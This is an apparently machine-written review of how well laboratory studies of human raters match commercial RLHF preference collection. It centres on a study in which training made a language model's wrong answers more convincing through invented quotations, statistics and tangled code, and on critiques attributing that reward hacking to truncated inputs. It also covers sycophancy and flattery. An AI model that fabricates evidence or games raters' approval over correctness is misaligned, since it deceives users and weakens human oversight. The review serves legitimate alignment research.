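# How well laboratory studies of human raters match commercial preference collection for language models

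## What does it mean for a rater study to match production?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. A rater is anyone who judges answers for this purpose, whether a contractor working through a queue, a user clicking the thumbs-up under a reply, or a participant in an experiment.

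Raters make mistakes, and training that rewards their approval also rewards whatever leads them to approve by mistake. A model may become more convincing without being right more often. Rater exploitation means a model gaining approval through errors in raters' judgement. The term does not refer to labour conditions, and raters' pay is relevant only if it affects how carefully they judge.

Researchers measure rater exploitation in laboratory studies, with raters they recruit themselves. A production pipeline, the process a developer uses to collect feedback and train a model for release, relies on different people working under different conditions. Outsiders see little of this process. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts preference data collection among the most opaque parts of the method. No laboratory study will match a production pipeline in every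 respect, so we need to identify which respects matter.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is "Reno". Answer B is "Los Angeles, because it sits on the Pacific coast, while Reno is inland in Nevada". Reno is further west by about a degree and a half of longitude, because the Californian coast slants south-east. A rater with only a minute and no map may well pick B, because it gives a reason and sounds like common sense.

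That judgement is a preference comparison. The screen may let the rater say how strong the preference is, for example on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary record in which B is "chosen" and A is "rejected". Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternative shown. The developer can still train on the comparison even if both answers are wrong.

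The developer gathers thousands of such records and fits a reward model to them, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives the two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

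$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give B a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead for B gives about 73%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If three raters in four preferred the Los Angeles answer, the best-fitting lead for B would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. The formula uses only the difference between scores and has no term for where the two cities are. A developer often has only one verdict on a given pair, so the reward model has to generalise from similar cases, and it may learn something like "answers with a confident reason tend to win".

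In the last step, the developer trains the language model itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If confident reasons raise the score, the policy will give them whether its answer is right or wrong. Training too hard against an imperfect score can raise the score while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning judgements of outputs from the current model or a recent version of it, so they may repeat the whole process several times.

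### True, human and training reward

In the Reno example, answer B gets three different scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) name all three in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the laboratory study that comes closest to testing the whole loop. The true reward is whether the output is correct, and B gets zero. The human reward is whether a rater approves the output, and B gets one. The training reward is the score the algorithm uses, and it is high for B because the reward model has learned from raters who like such answers.

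Wen and colleagues describe true reward as the verdict of experts, often several together, with no time limit. Collecting such verdicts for every output in a training run would be too expensive, so laboratory studies use questions whose answers are already known.

Training reward can diverge from human reward when the reward model, or whatever automatic score replaces it, predicts people's judgments badly. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarising model that was trained on a measure of word overlap and learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. Nobody reading those summaries would have approved them, so the score failed but no rater was fooled. Rater exploitation also requires human reward to diverge from true reward. This is harder for a policy to achieve, because training exposes it to the score and never directly to the people who will judge it afterwards, yet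 a habit that raises the score must also win their approval. Experiments on reward models alone therefore cannot settle whether rater exploitation occurs, and people have to judge the trained model's outputs.

Approval that rises faster than correctness is a warning sign, but it isn't sufficient evidence, because raters might only have stopped rejecting correct answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, is more informative. In an invented example, a rater checks 20 of a model's answers from before training and 20 from after, and the model gets 12 right each time.

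| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the rater approves | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Wrong answers that the rater approves | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correctness | 60% | 60% |
| Approval | 70% | 80% |
| Rater's error rate | 30% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 75% |

The model has not improved, but its approval has risen by ten percentage points, and all of the gain comes from wrong answers.

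Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, if the model learned to answer the easy questions, only hard ones would remain in the calculation. Raters miss errors on those anyway, so the rate would rise even if the model had become no more persuasive. (Their formula uses the symbol for training reward where the wording clearly requires human reward.) They found that the rate increased by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for computer programs.

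### Ecological validity, old and new

Such figures come from particular people under particular conditions, and psychologists have argued since at least the 1940s about what they show about other people and conditions. Their usual term for this is ecological validity, though its meaning has changed over time.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, used "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it stands for. He cited preliminary work by Stanford Seidner on magazine photographs, in which an object's height in the picture correlated at about .6 with its real distance and its brightness at about .2, so height had the greater ecological validity as a cue to distance. Brunswik thought a well-adapted perceiver should rely on cues according to their validity, but people's actual reliance can differ. In a commentary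 called *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (2020), Holleman, Hooge and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone guessing a stranger's age from hair, skin, posture and clothes, some of which are much better guides than others.

This older sense describes the mechanism of rater exploitation rather well. A rater who cannot check an answer directly judges it by cues, such as a quotation that seems to support it, a coherent argument, or the absence of obvious mistakes. Each cue correlates somewhat with correctness. Training against raters' approval can weaken that correlation, because the policy learns to produce the cue whether or not the answer is right. The programmers whom Wen and colleagues recruited often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. After training, wrong programs contained less of this code, so not finding any was weaker evidence that a program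 was correct.

Brunswik had another idea, representative design, which later writers have often conflated with the previous one. He complained that experimenters sampled people carefully but took hardly any care in sampling the situations they put people in. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that researchers can generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. When Brunswik tried this himself, an assistant stopped a student at random moments of her ordinary day, 174 times in all, and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. He conceded that the study took an almost inordinate amount of working time.

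In current usage, ecological validity mostly means likeness to life outside the laboratory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or allows generalisation to them. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that hardly anyone who uses the term this way says which part of the world they mean or how much likeness is enough. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same experiment without either having to give a criterion. Holleman and colleagues trace the problem to a nineteenth-century dispute in which Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had not named a single concrete respect in which the boxes were unfit for the purpose.

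It seems to me fair to side with Thorndike here.

Anybody who calls a rater study unrealistic should say in what respect, as Thorndike demands. OECS accepts the shift in the meaning of "ecological validity" more readily, on the ground that terms evolve, but it too warns against using the concept as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. It recommends judging setting, stimuli and responses separately.

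A rater study matches production to the extent that its conditions and findings represent the particular setting to which someone applies its conclusions. If left undefined, "production" can be as vague as "real world", because commercial feedback comes from several sources. Lambert describes professional workforces who label data under contract, chatbot users who occasionally see two replies and pick one, and thumbs-up buttons. A study might closely resemble one of these and barely resemble the others.

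External validity is broader. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* adopts a standard definition, under which external validity is whether a causal relationship holds when persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. Ecological validity, in the sense just given, concerns the fit with one named setting. A study could copy one company's rating operation exactly and still reveal little about what happens at other companies. An effect found among students, freelancers and experts alike would have good external validity even if none of those experiments resembled contract work.

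### The two places where raters appear

Studies of rater exploitation use people in two roles. Some supply the judgements from which the training reward comes, and others look at the trained model's outputs so that researchers can test whether it misleads people. Either group can differ from production raters, with different consequences. Discussions of realism tend to focus on the second group, who are the visible participants.

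Wen and colleagues used separate sources of judgements to train their models and to evaluate them. For the reading task, they built one reward model from judgements in an earlier experiment, whose raters had no time limit, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple automatic tests, which imitated the checks they had watched people make in a pilot study. The evaluators were 35 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork and 10 students, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

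The people who provide the training signal determine which mistakes a policy can learn to exploit. If they are more careful than production raters, they reward fewer errors, so the policy has less to exploit and the study will tend to understate the problem. The people who evaluate the trained policy determine how much of the learned behaviour gets past a human check. If they are more hurried or less expert than production raters, they will probably miss more of it, and the study will tend to overstate the problem. When an experiment has both biases, a description of the participants isn't enough to tell which one is larger.

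Measurement also depends on whom the participants represent. They might represent the contractors whose approvals feed the next round of training, the developer's staff spot-checking a new model, or the customers who will act on its answers. A contractor following a rulebook and a customer skimming a reply could produce very different false positive rates for the same model.

### Which differences matter

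The conditions in which a study can depart from production fall under a few heads:

- Time, both the minutes available for each item and the minutes that raters actually spend.
- Pay and checking: whether money depends on being right, on speed or on agreeing with colleagues, and who reviews the work.
- Instructions, including whether they ask raters to verify facts or only to pick the answer they like better, and how much practice raters get.
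- The screen and the tasks. A rater may see one answer or two, may or may not have the source document to hand, and may face questions with a settled answer or open-ended requests.
- Rounds of training. A developer who collects fresh judgements on each new version has a chance to catch a bad habit, and also a chance to reinforce it.

A difference in any of these respects matters only if it changes the result, and the result of interest is usually how much something changes, not its level. Suppose hurried raters accept 45 of 100 wrong answers before the model is trained and 65 after, while unhurried raters accept 25 and 45. Hurried raters miss many more errors, but training has the same effect in both groups, an increase of 20 points. If the unhurried raters had instead gone from 25 to 27, the effect of training would depend almost entirely on raters being hurried. Showing that production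 raters are slower, better paid or more expert than a study's participants does not establish which of these cases applies.

Superficial likeness is not a safe guide either. Brunswik describes a depth-perception test from the Second World War in which inductees had to line up rods at equal distance with almost no cue except the difference between the two eyes' images. The test looked relevant to flying, but it did not predict how well flyers judged depth when landing an aeroplane, where other cues are plentiful. His survey of the student's ordinary day supported one older finding from artificial experiments but not another. It supported Weber's law for judgements of length (roughly, that people's errors grow in proportion to the size they are judging). It did not support the textbook illusion that vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones, though the evidence was thin, with only 25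 vertical cases.

A finding does not always need to apply outside the laboratory to be useful. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many experiments make no prediction about life outside the laboratory, and that an artificial result can be valuable because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. *The Criteria of Sound Research*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which help explain why people have hurt strangers on an authority's orders, even though few people ever receive such orders. By that standard, one sound demonstration that ordinary RLHF can make a model's errors more convincing is enough to refute the claim that it never does. But a developer deciding how much to spend on slower or more expert raters needs to know the size of the effect under its own conditions, which such a demonstration does not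 provide.

The natural way to learn about the size of an effect is to measure it in several settings and see whether it stays the same. Mitchell (2012), writing about psychology in general, calls such comparisons a good first test of whether laboratory results generalise. He adds that agreement is informative only to the extent that the settings are diverse, and that when results disagree, researchers still have to find out why. For rater exploitation, the comparison usually lacks the setting people most want to know about, commercial preference collection, because companies seldom publish their data.

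## What did laboratory studies do, and what did they find?

The laboratory side of the comparison relies largely on one experiment, which Wen and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They had people judge a model's answers, trained the model on a stand-in for human approval, and had people judge its answers again. Most of the other experiments involve no training and test how people respond to text deliberately made persuasive, confident or flattering. Nobody asked Wen and colleagues' models to mislead, so if their errors became more convincing, the training caused it.

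### The tasks and the training rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Groups of three to five people had decided the right answers without a time limit. From the four options for each question, the researchers kept only the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it.

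The programming problems came from a collection called APPS. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first taught Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 reference programs. They then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that nudges a model step by step towards outputs with higher scores. The scores came from three sources:

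- **Untimed judgements.** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging arguments about QuALITY questions in an earlier experiment.
- **Chatbot Arena votes.** A second reward model for the same reading task learned from 38,716 comparisons.
- **The two simplest unit tests.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two tests that the untrained model's programs passed most often.

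The two-test score roughly matches how programmers tested code in the pilot study, where they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.59 between the score and their raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). The score predicted the verdicts better than actual correctness did, which correlated with them at only 0.49.

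The study's own raters influenced the training only through that pilot. Giving the reading raters thirty minutes instead of three might have greatly changed the measured error rates, but it would not have changed the trained models.

### How the raters worked

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each person judged ten practice arguments. The researchers then dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. They also hired 20 programmers and kept 10, after removing people who handed in ChatGPT-style evaluations or wrote careless tests. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the original group.

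Raters on the reading task saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The interface blocked copying to stop raters from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice.

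Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection. A verdict on the reading task earned \$3 if it was right and \$1.50 if it was wrong. Programmers earned \$9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, \$4 for a correct one at 75%, \$2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict at 75%, and \$1 for a wrong one at full confidence. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities.

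### What changed after training

For each dataset, raters judged outputs on 250 questions. Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment while correctness barely improved.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
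| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The 24.1% and 18.3% increases in the false positive rate given in the abstract are in percentage points and come from the first and last rows. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness did not change, the approval gained from wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. For programs that is about 14 points, which is the whole increase. With Chatbot Arena votes it is about 8 of the 9.4 points. With untimed judgements, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points (as a share of all answers) and approvals of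 right answers fell by about 5, so overall approval rose only modestly.

The reading task was very hard for both the raters and the model. Guessing between the two options would be wrong half the time. Raters were wrong about 42% of the time before the model's training and 58.5% after it. The model was also close to chance in the Chatbot Arena version, where ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination of the training code, puts its correctness at about 52% before training and 50% after. A model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones has little to gain from aiming for correctness. The re-examination argues that faults in the training code caused much of the model's poor performance and inflated the effect on raters, but it did not repeat the human study.

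### What the comparison holds constant

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps their difficulty constant. Questions in the reading task had only two options, so a model that was wrong both times chose the same wrong answer, and only the argument shown to raters changed.

The results for programs are harder to interpret, because one wrong program can be closer to working than another. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model's program failed every official test, while the trained model's program passed 26.8% of them and the rater wrongly judged it correct. Some of the additional approval may therefore have gone to programs that were closer to working. In another example, the trained model's program looked better to the rater even though it passed 26.8% of the tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

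The researchers chose their questions to allow this comparison. Of the 250 questions, 200 were ones that both versions of the model got right or both got wrong, with the two kinds balanced, and 50 were ones that only one version got right. When calculating approval, correctness and error rates, they reweighted the results to represent the full set of questions. Given the balance, each false positive rate probably rests on about 100 questions. If each output received one verdict (the paper doesn't give the number), the margin of error on each rise would be about 13 percentage points either way. All three rises exceed that margin, the one for programs by the least.

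The result also held for most individual raters. After training, error rates rose for 71% of reading raters in the version with untimed judgements, 76% in the version with Chatbot Arena votes, and 90% of the programmers. Tests comparing each rater's error rates before and after training gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is weak evidence, as expected with only ten programmers.

The results don't suggest that raters tried less hard when they judged the trained model's output. When evaluating programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's output and 540 on the earlier output, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both conditions, so we can't tell whether they would have taken longer on one without the limit.

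As a further control, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with the true one, training models only for correctness, and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than before. This supports the idea that the flawed reward was responsible. For the reading task, though, part of the explanation is that this training did not reward good arguments. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counts as rejection. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a similar tension in grade-school mathematics between how well a model performs and how easily people can judge its solutions.

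The raters' written explanations suggest what misled them. On the reading task, models invented supporting evidence both before and after training, but the evidence they invented before training was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, a model defending a wrong answer about open-access publishing supplied dates, researchers' names and figures in billions of dollars, and the rater agreed because of the statistics. Before training, arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters to the problem. After training, they defended the same option throughout. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters resorted to running tests, but wrong programs could pass all three to five that a rater wrote.

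### Tone, agreement and flattery

Other experiments isolate some of the cues that lead raters to accept a wrong answer, without training a model to produce them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined the effect of a confident tone. They added hidden instructions before models' prompts to make the answers more cautious or more assertive, and had workers from the research platform Prolific check the answers for several types of error. To estimate the true error rates, they also checked a subset of 300 outputs for each type of error themselves.

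| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by workers | Factual errors marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers marked factual errors in ordinary answers about a fifth as often as the authors did, and in assertive answers about a tenth as often. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly across the five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), each of the authors' percentages rests on about 60 answers, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% could be only two or three answers. The gap between workers and authors is much too large to be explained by the small number of answers.

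The instructions told these workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was above £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors. Some workers also seem to have judged by general impression. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, which could be true despite being irrelevant, and workers marked these down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance.

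A separate group of workers rated overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, so training on such scores could reward models for sounding confident. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

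Agreement with the reader is another cue. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply refuted the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other supported it persuasively. Five workers judged each of 266 pairs. They generally preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

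This experiment differs from ordinary preference collection in ways that pull in opposite directions. The researchers had instructed a model to deceive its readers subtly, drawn 4,096 attempts at each false reply, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary training may never produce anything so polished, so the result may overstate what a rater usually faces. The workers also could not consult outside sources. On the other hand, they were not the people who held the mistaken belief. A chatbot user rating a reply that agrees with them has an additional reason to like it, and for that source of feedback the experiment may understate the problem. (The authors also concede that a few of their 266 misconceptions may be true.)

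Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could test the reward model used to train Claude 2, a commercial product. Outsiders normally lack such access. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the false reply to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. It preferred false replies to a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time, which is less alarming because a bare correction explains nothing. They also analysed 15,000 comparisons from preference data that Anthropic had released. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points.

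*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the earlier claim about preference data. It re-examines the same Anthropic data, along with Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing was the right thing to do. A raw count of agreeable replies will therefore exaggerate how much training on the data makes a model flatter users, because it includes cases where people rightly rewarded agreement with a correct statement.

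In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people towards wrong answers, sometimes using flattery. In one analysis, the odds of persuading someone were 1.83 times as high in conversations containing flattery, after allowing for the persuader's other tactics. Flattery may not have caused the difference, since persuaders may have flattered people who were already being persuaded. False statements appeared in 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations and misleading ones in 37%. The deception was deliberate, as were the false replies in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, so the study shows what kinds of deception can work on people, but not how often ordinary training would produce them.

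### Does checking help?

*Confirmation bias (2025)* gives some reason to doubt that raters with more time and a search engine would catch most of these errors. Its participants knew that a system was usually but not always right. In the second of its two studies, they became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalyzed earlier experiments with more hopeful results, and found that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

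People may also miss a correction in a response they read. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked Prolific participants to rate the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most of the ways models objected to a false statement did not reliably convey the objection to participants. The experiment tested both indirectly worded objections and objections mixed with agreement. So a rater who prefers a misleading answer has not necessarily considered a clear correction and rejected it.

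An opposing argument may help a rater more than extra time alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared two arrangements. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. When the researchers selected consultants for persuasiveness, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for winning. Some judges were language models, so not all of these results concern human raters, and the researchers regard the results as weak evidence that well-played debate favours the truth.

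The consultancy result fits what Wen and colleagues found, as expected, since they also had a single model defend a single answer. One of their reward models was trained on untimed judgements from Khan and colleagues' experiment. Training with that reward model still produced a large rise in false positives, although the reward model may not have captured much of the raters' care.

### Conditions side by side

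The three studies closest to ordinary rating work differ on almost every condition, as the table shows. Only one gives a time limit. One gives no pay, which makes it hard to compare its workers with paid contractors.

| Condition | Wen and colleagues | Hosking and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 35 Upwork freelancers; 10 students | Native English speakers on Prolific; number not reported | Crowd workers; platform not named, number not given in the text |
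| Screening | Ten practice items; weak or careless raters removed | Perfect approval record on earlier tasks; attention checks | Two rounds; criteria not reported |
| Time limit | 3 minutes per reading answer; 10 per program | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pay | \$1.50 or \$3 per reading answer; \$1 to \$9 per program, depending on accuracy | £0.30 per pair for quality scores; £0.60 for error checks | Not reported |
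| Question put to raters | Is this output correct? | How good is each answer? Separate group: which errors does it contain? | Which answer is better? |
| Means of checking | The passage; raters' own tests for programs | Wikipedia or Google for factual errors | No outside sources |
| Verdicts collected | Number per output not reported | Four per output | Five per pair |
| Origin of the misleading quality | Training on a stand-in for approval | Instructions about tone | An instruction to deceive, then selection by a reward model |

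## Was the training in the main study realistic?

Wen and colleagues trained models and then had people judge their answers. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who re-examined the study in ICLR Blogposts, originally meant to build on it. When they reran its code for the reading task, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of the questions. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

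The model answered B to nearly everything, which a model that had read the story should not do. Chandna and colleagues checked the code and found that the model had usually received only the opening of the story.

### What the models had to work with

During training, the code kept only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that is about eight and a half times the limit used in training.

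To find out how much the cutting mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o both the full and shortened version of each story and asked whether the shortened version was enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Nobody checked those judgements against human ones, but GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly, respectively, when given the full story, so it could at least do the task.

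These figures imply a low limit on how often the policy can be right. If it correctly answers every validation question that can be answered from the fragment (13.6% of them) and guesses between the two options on the rest, it will be right 13.6% + 86.4%/2, or about 57%, of the time. Partial clues and the wording of the options might raise that a little. The model was right about 52% of the time before RLHF, so it had little room to improve.

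The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. The reward model built from untimed judgements had also learned without the stories. The one built from Chatbot Arena votes had learned from users' prompts and the replies to them, but during the policy's training it had to score arguments about a story without the story.

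Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper by Wen and colleagues mentions none of this, which is a slight overstatement. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the list also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received a fragment of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

### How a policy learns to bluff

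Imagine a story in which somebody sabotages a ship's radio, and a question asking whether it was the engineer or the cook. The engineer did it, in a scene halfway through, long after the cut. The policy can blame either man, and it can argue vaguely or invent a quotation. The reward model cannot look for the quotation in the story, so it might give these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Argument | Blames the engineer (right) | Blames the cook (wrong) |
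|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With an invented quotation | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The training algorithm makes an output more likely if it scores above the policy's average. If the policy starts by producing all four kinds of output equally often, its average score is 0.55. Arguments with invented quotations score 0.25 above that average and vague ones 0.25 below it, so training pushes the policy towards inventing quotations. Outputs that blame the engineer and outputs that blame the cook both average 0.55, so training doesn't favour the right answer. After many such steps the policy is still right half the time, but it now argues confidently from invented quotations, whether it blames the engineer or the cook.

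A real reward model would not score the two answers exactly equally. One may sound more plausible to someone who hasn't read the story, and the policy can learn to choose it, but plausibility is a weak guide to what happened in a work of fiction. If B is right about as often as A, a policy also loses nothing by always answering B, which would explain why training did not correct the habit that Chandna and colleagues noticed.

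Neither the policy nor the reward model had the story, so sounding right was almost the only way for the policy to score higher. Giving the story to the policy alone would have let it find the right answer, but it would have received no extra reward for giving that answer unless true arguments happened to sound better. If the reward model alone had seen the story, it would have given invented quotations lower scores, and the policy might have learned to argue more cautiously.

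Wen and colleagues ran a control in which they rewarded only true answers, and they took its success as a sign that they had implemented RLHF correctly. That success is fair evidence that the algorithm worked, but it does not show that the policy and the reward model had adequate information in the main experiment.

The re-examination casts doubt on the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline produced the model's arguments, but it doesn't invalidate the human measurements. Raters accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they had the passage on screen. The arguments were therefore good enough to fool people who could, in principle, have checked them.

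### The reruns

Chandna and colleagues tested their explanation on the version of the reading task that used Chatbot Arena votes. They reproduced the original training result, repaired the setup, and then removed most of the text again while keeping their other changes.

| Run | Model | Story | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Llama 2, 7B | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Answer first, then argument | Training reward rose; accuracy fell slightly |
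| Repaired | Llama 3.1, 8B | Complete for both | Reasoning first, then answer | Accuracy rose to about 70% |
| Repaired, text removed again | Llama 3.1, 8B | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Reasoning first, then answer | Accuracy stayed near chance; original pattern did not return |

The main study reports the accuracy gain in the repaired run as 49% to 72% in one place and 36% to 70% in another. The lower starting figure comes from the training curves. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to finish. Either way, the repaired model clearly learned to use the stories, though its accuracy stayed well below GPT-4o's 92%.

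The difference between the last two runs is strong evidence that missing text kept the models from becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence about what caused the reward hacking (here, a rising training reward without the intended improvement). Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but the original pattern did not return when their last run reintroduced the same fault. Something else they had changed, either the newer model or the new prompts, must also have mattered, and they did not test those separately.

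Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model to distrust unverified ones. Inventing evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled its raters. If the checker worked as described, it would have discouraged that tactic even without the story, and few production reward models are likely to have such a checker.

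Chandna and colleagues argue that the original finding looks fragile whichever change removed the effect. If it was the change of model, the effect may not carry over to other models. If it was the change of prompts, a modest step towards realism was enough to remove the effect. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

Whether a run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. For the last run, Chandna and colleagues count it as hacking only if the training reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues use a wider definition, in which the training reward improves a great deal and the true reward does not. A run whose training reward improves a great deal while accuracy stays at chance would be hacking under the wider definition but not the narrower one. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two percentage points, so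 a small difference in results can determine whether a run shows a fall at all.

Nobody showed the repaired model's answers to human raters. About 28% of them were still wrong, and raters might have found those more convincing than the wrong answers from before training. If the false positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original version with Chatbot Arena votes, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% (47% of 51%) to about 20% (70% of 28%). Users would have been slightly better off overall, but the remaining errors would have been much harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues treat hacking of the reward model as an important precondition for hacking people, but a reward model can reward both accuracy and persuasiveness, and a policy can then gain both.

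The reruns covered only one of the three versions of the experiment. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why the version with untimed judgements would avoid the same problem, since that reward model also lacked the stories, but they did not rerun it. Each run with full stories needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and they had an academic budget.

### The programming task

The critique is much weaker for programs. The training code allowed 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the solution. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this cut short about 35% of the problems in their summary, and roughly 30% in the more detailed check. Some reference solutions also exceeded the output limit.

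The output limit might have encouraged dense code, since a program that ran past it would be cut off and probably fail. Dense code is harder to read, so the limit, rather than pressure to win approval, could partly explain why the raters found the trained model's wrong programs harder to read. An incomplete problem statement might also have led the model to write needlessly complicated programs to try to cover whatever the missing part required.

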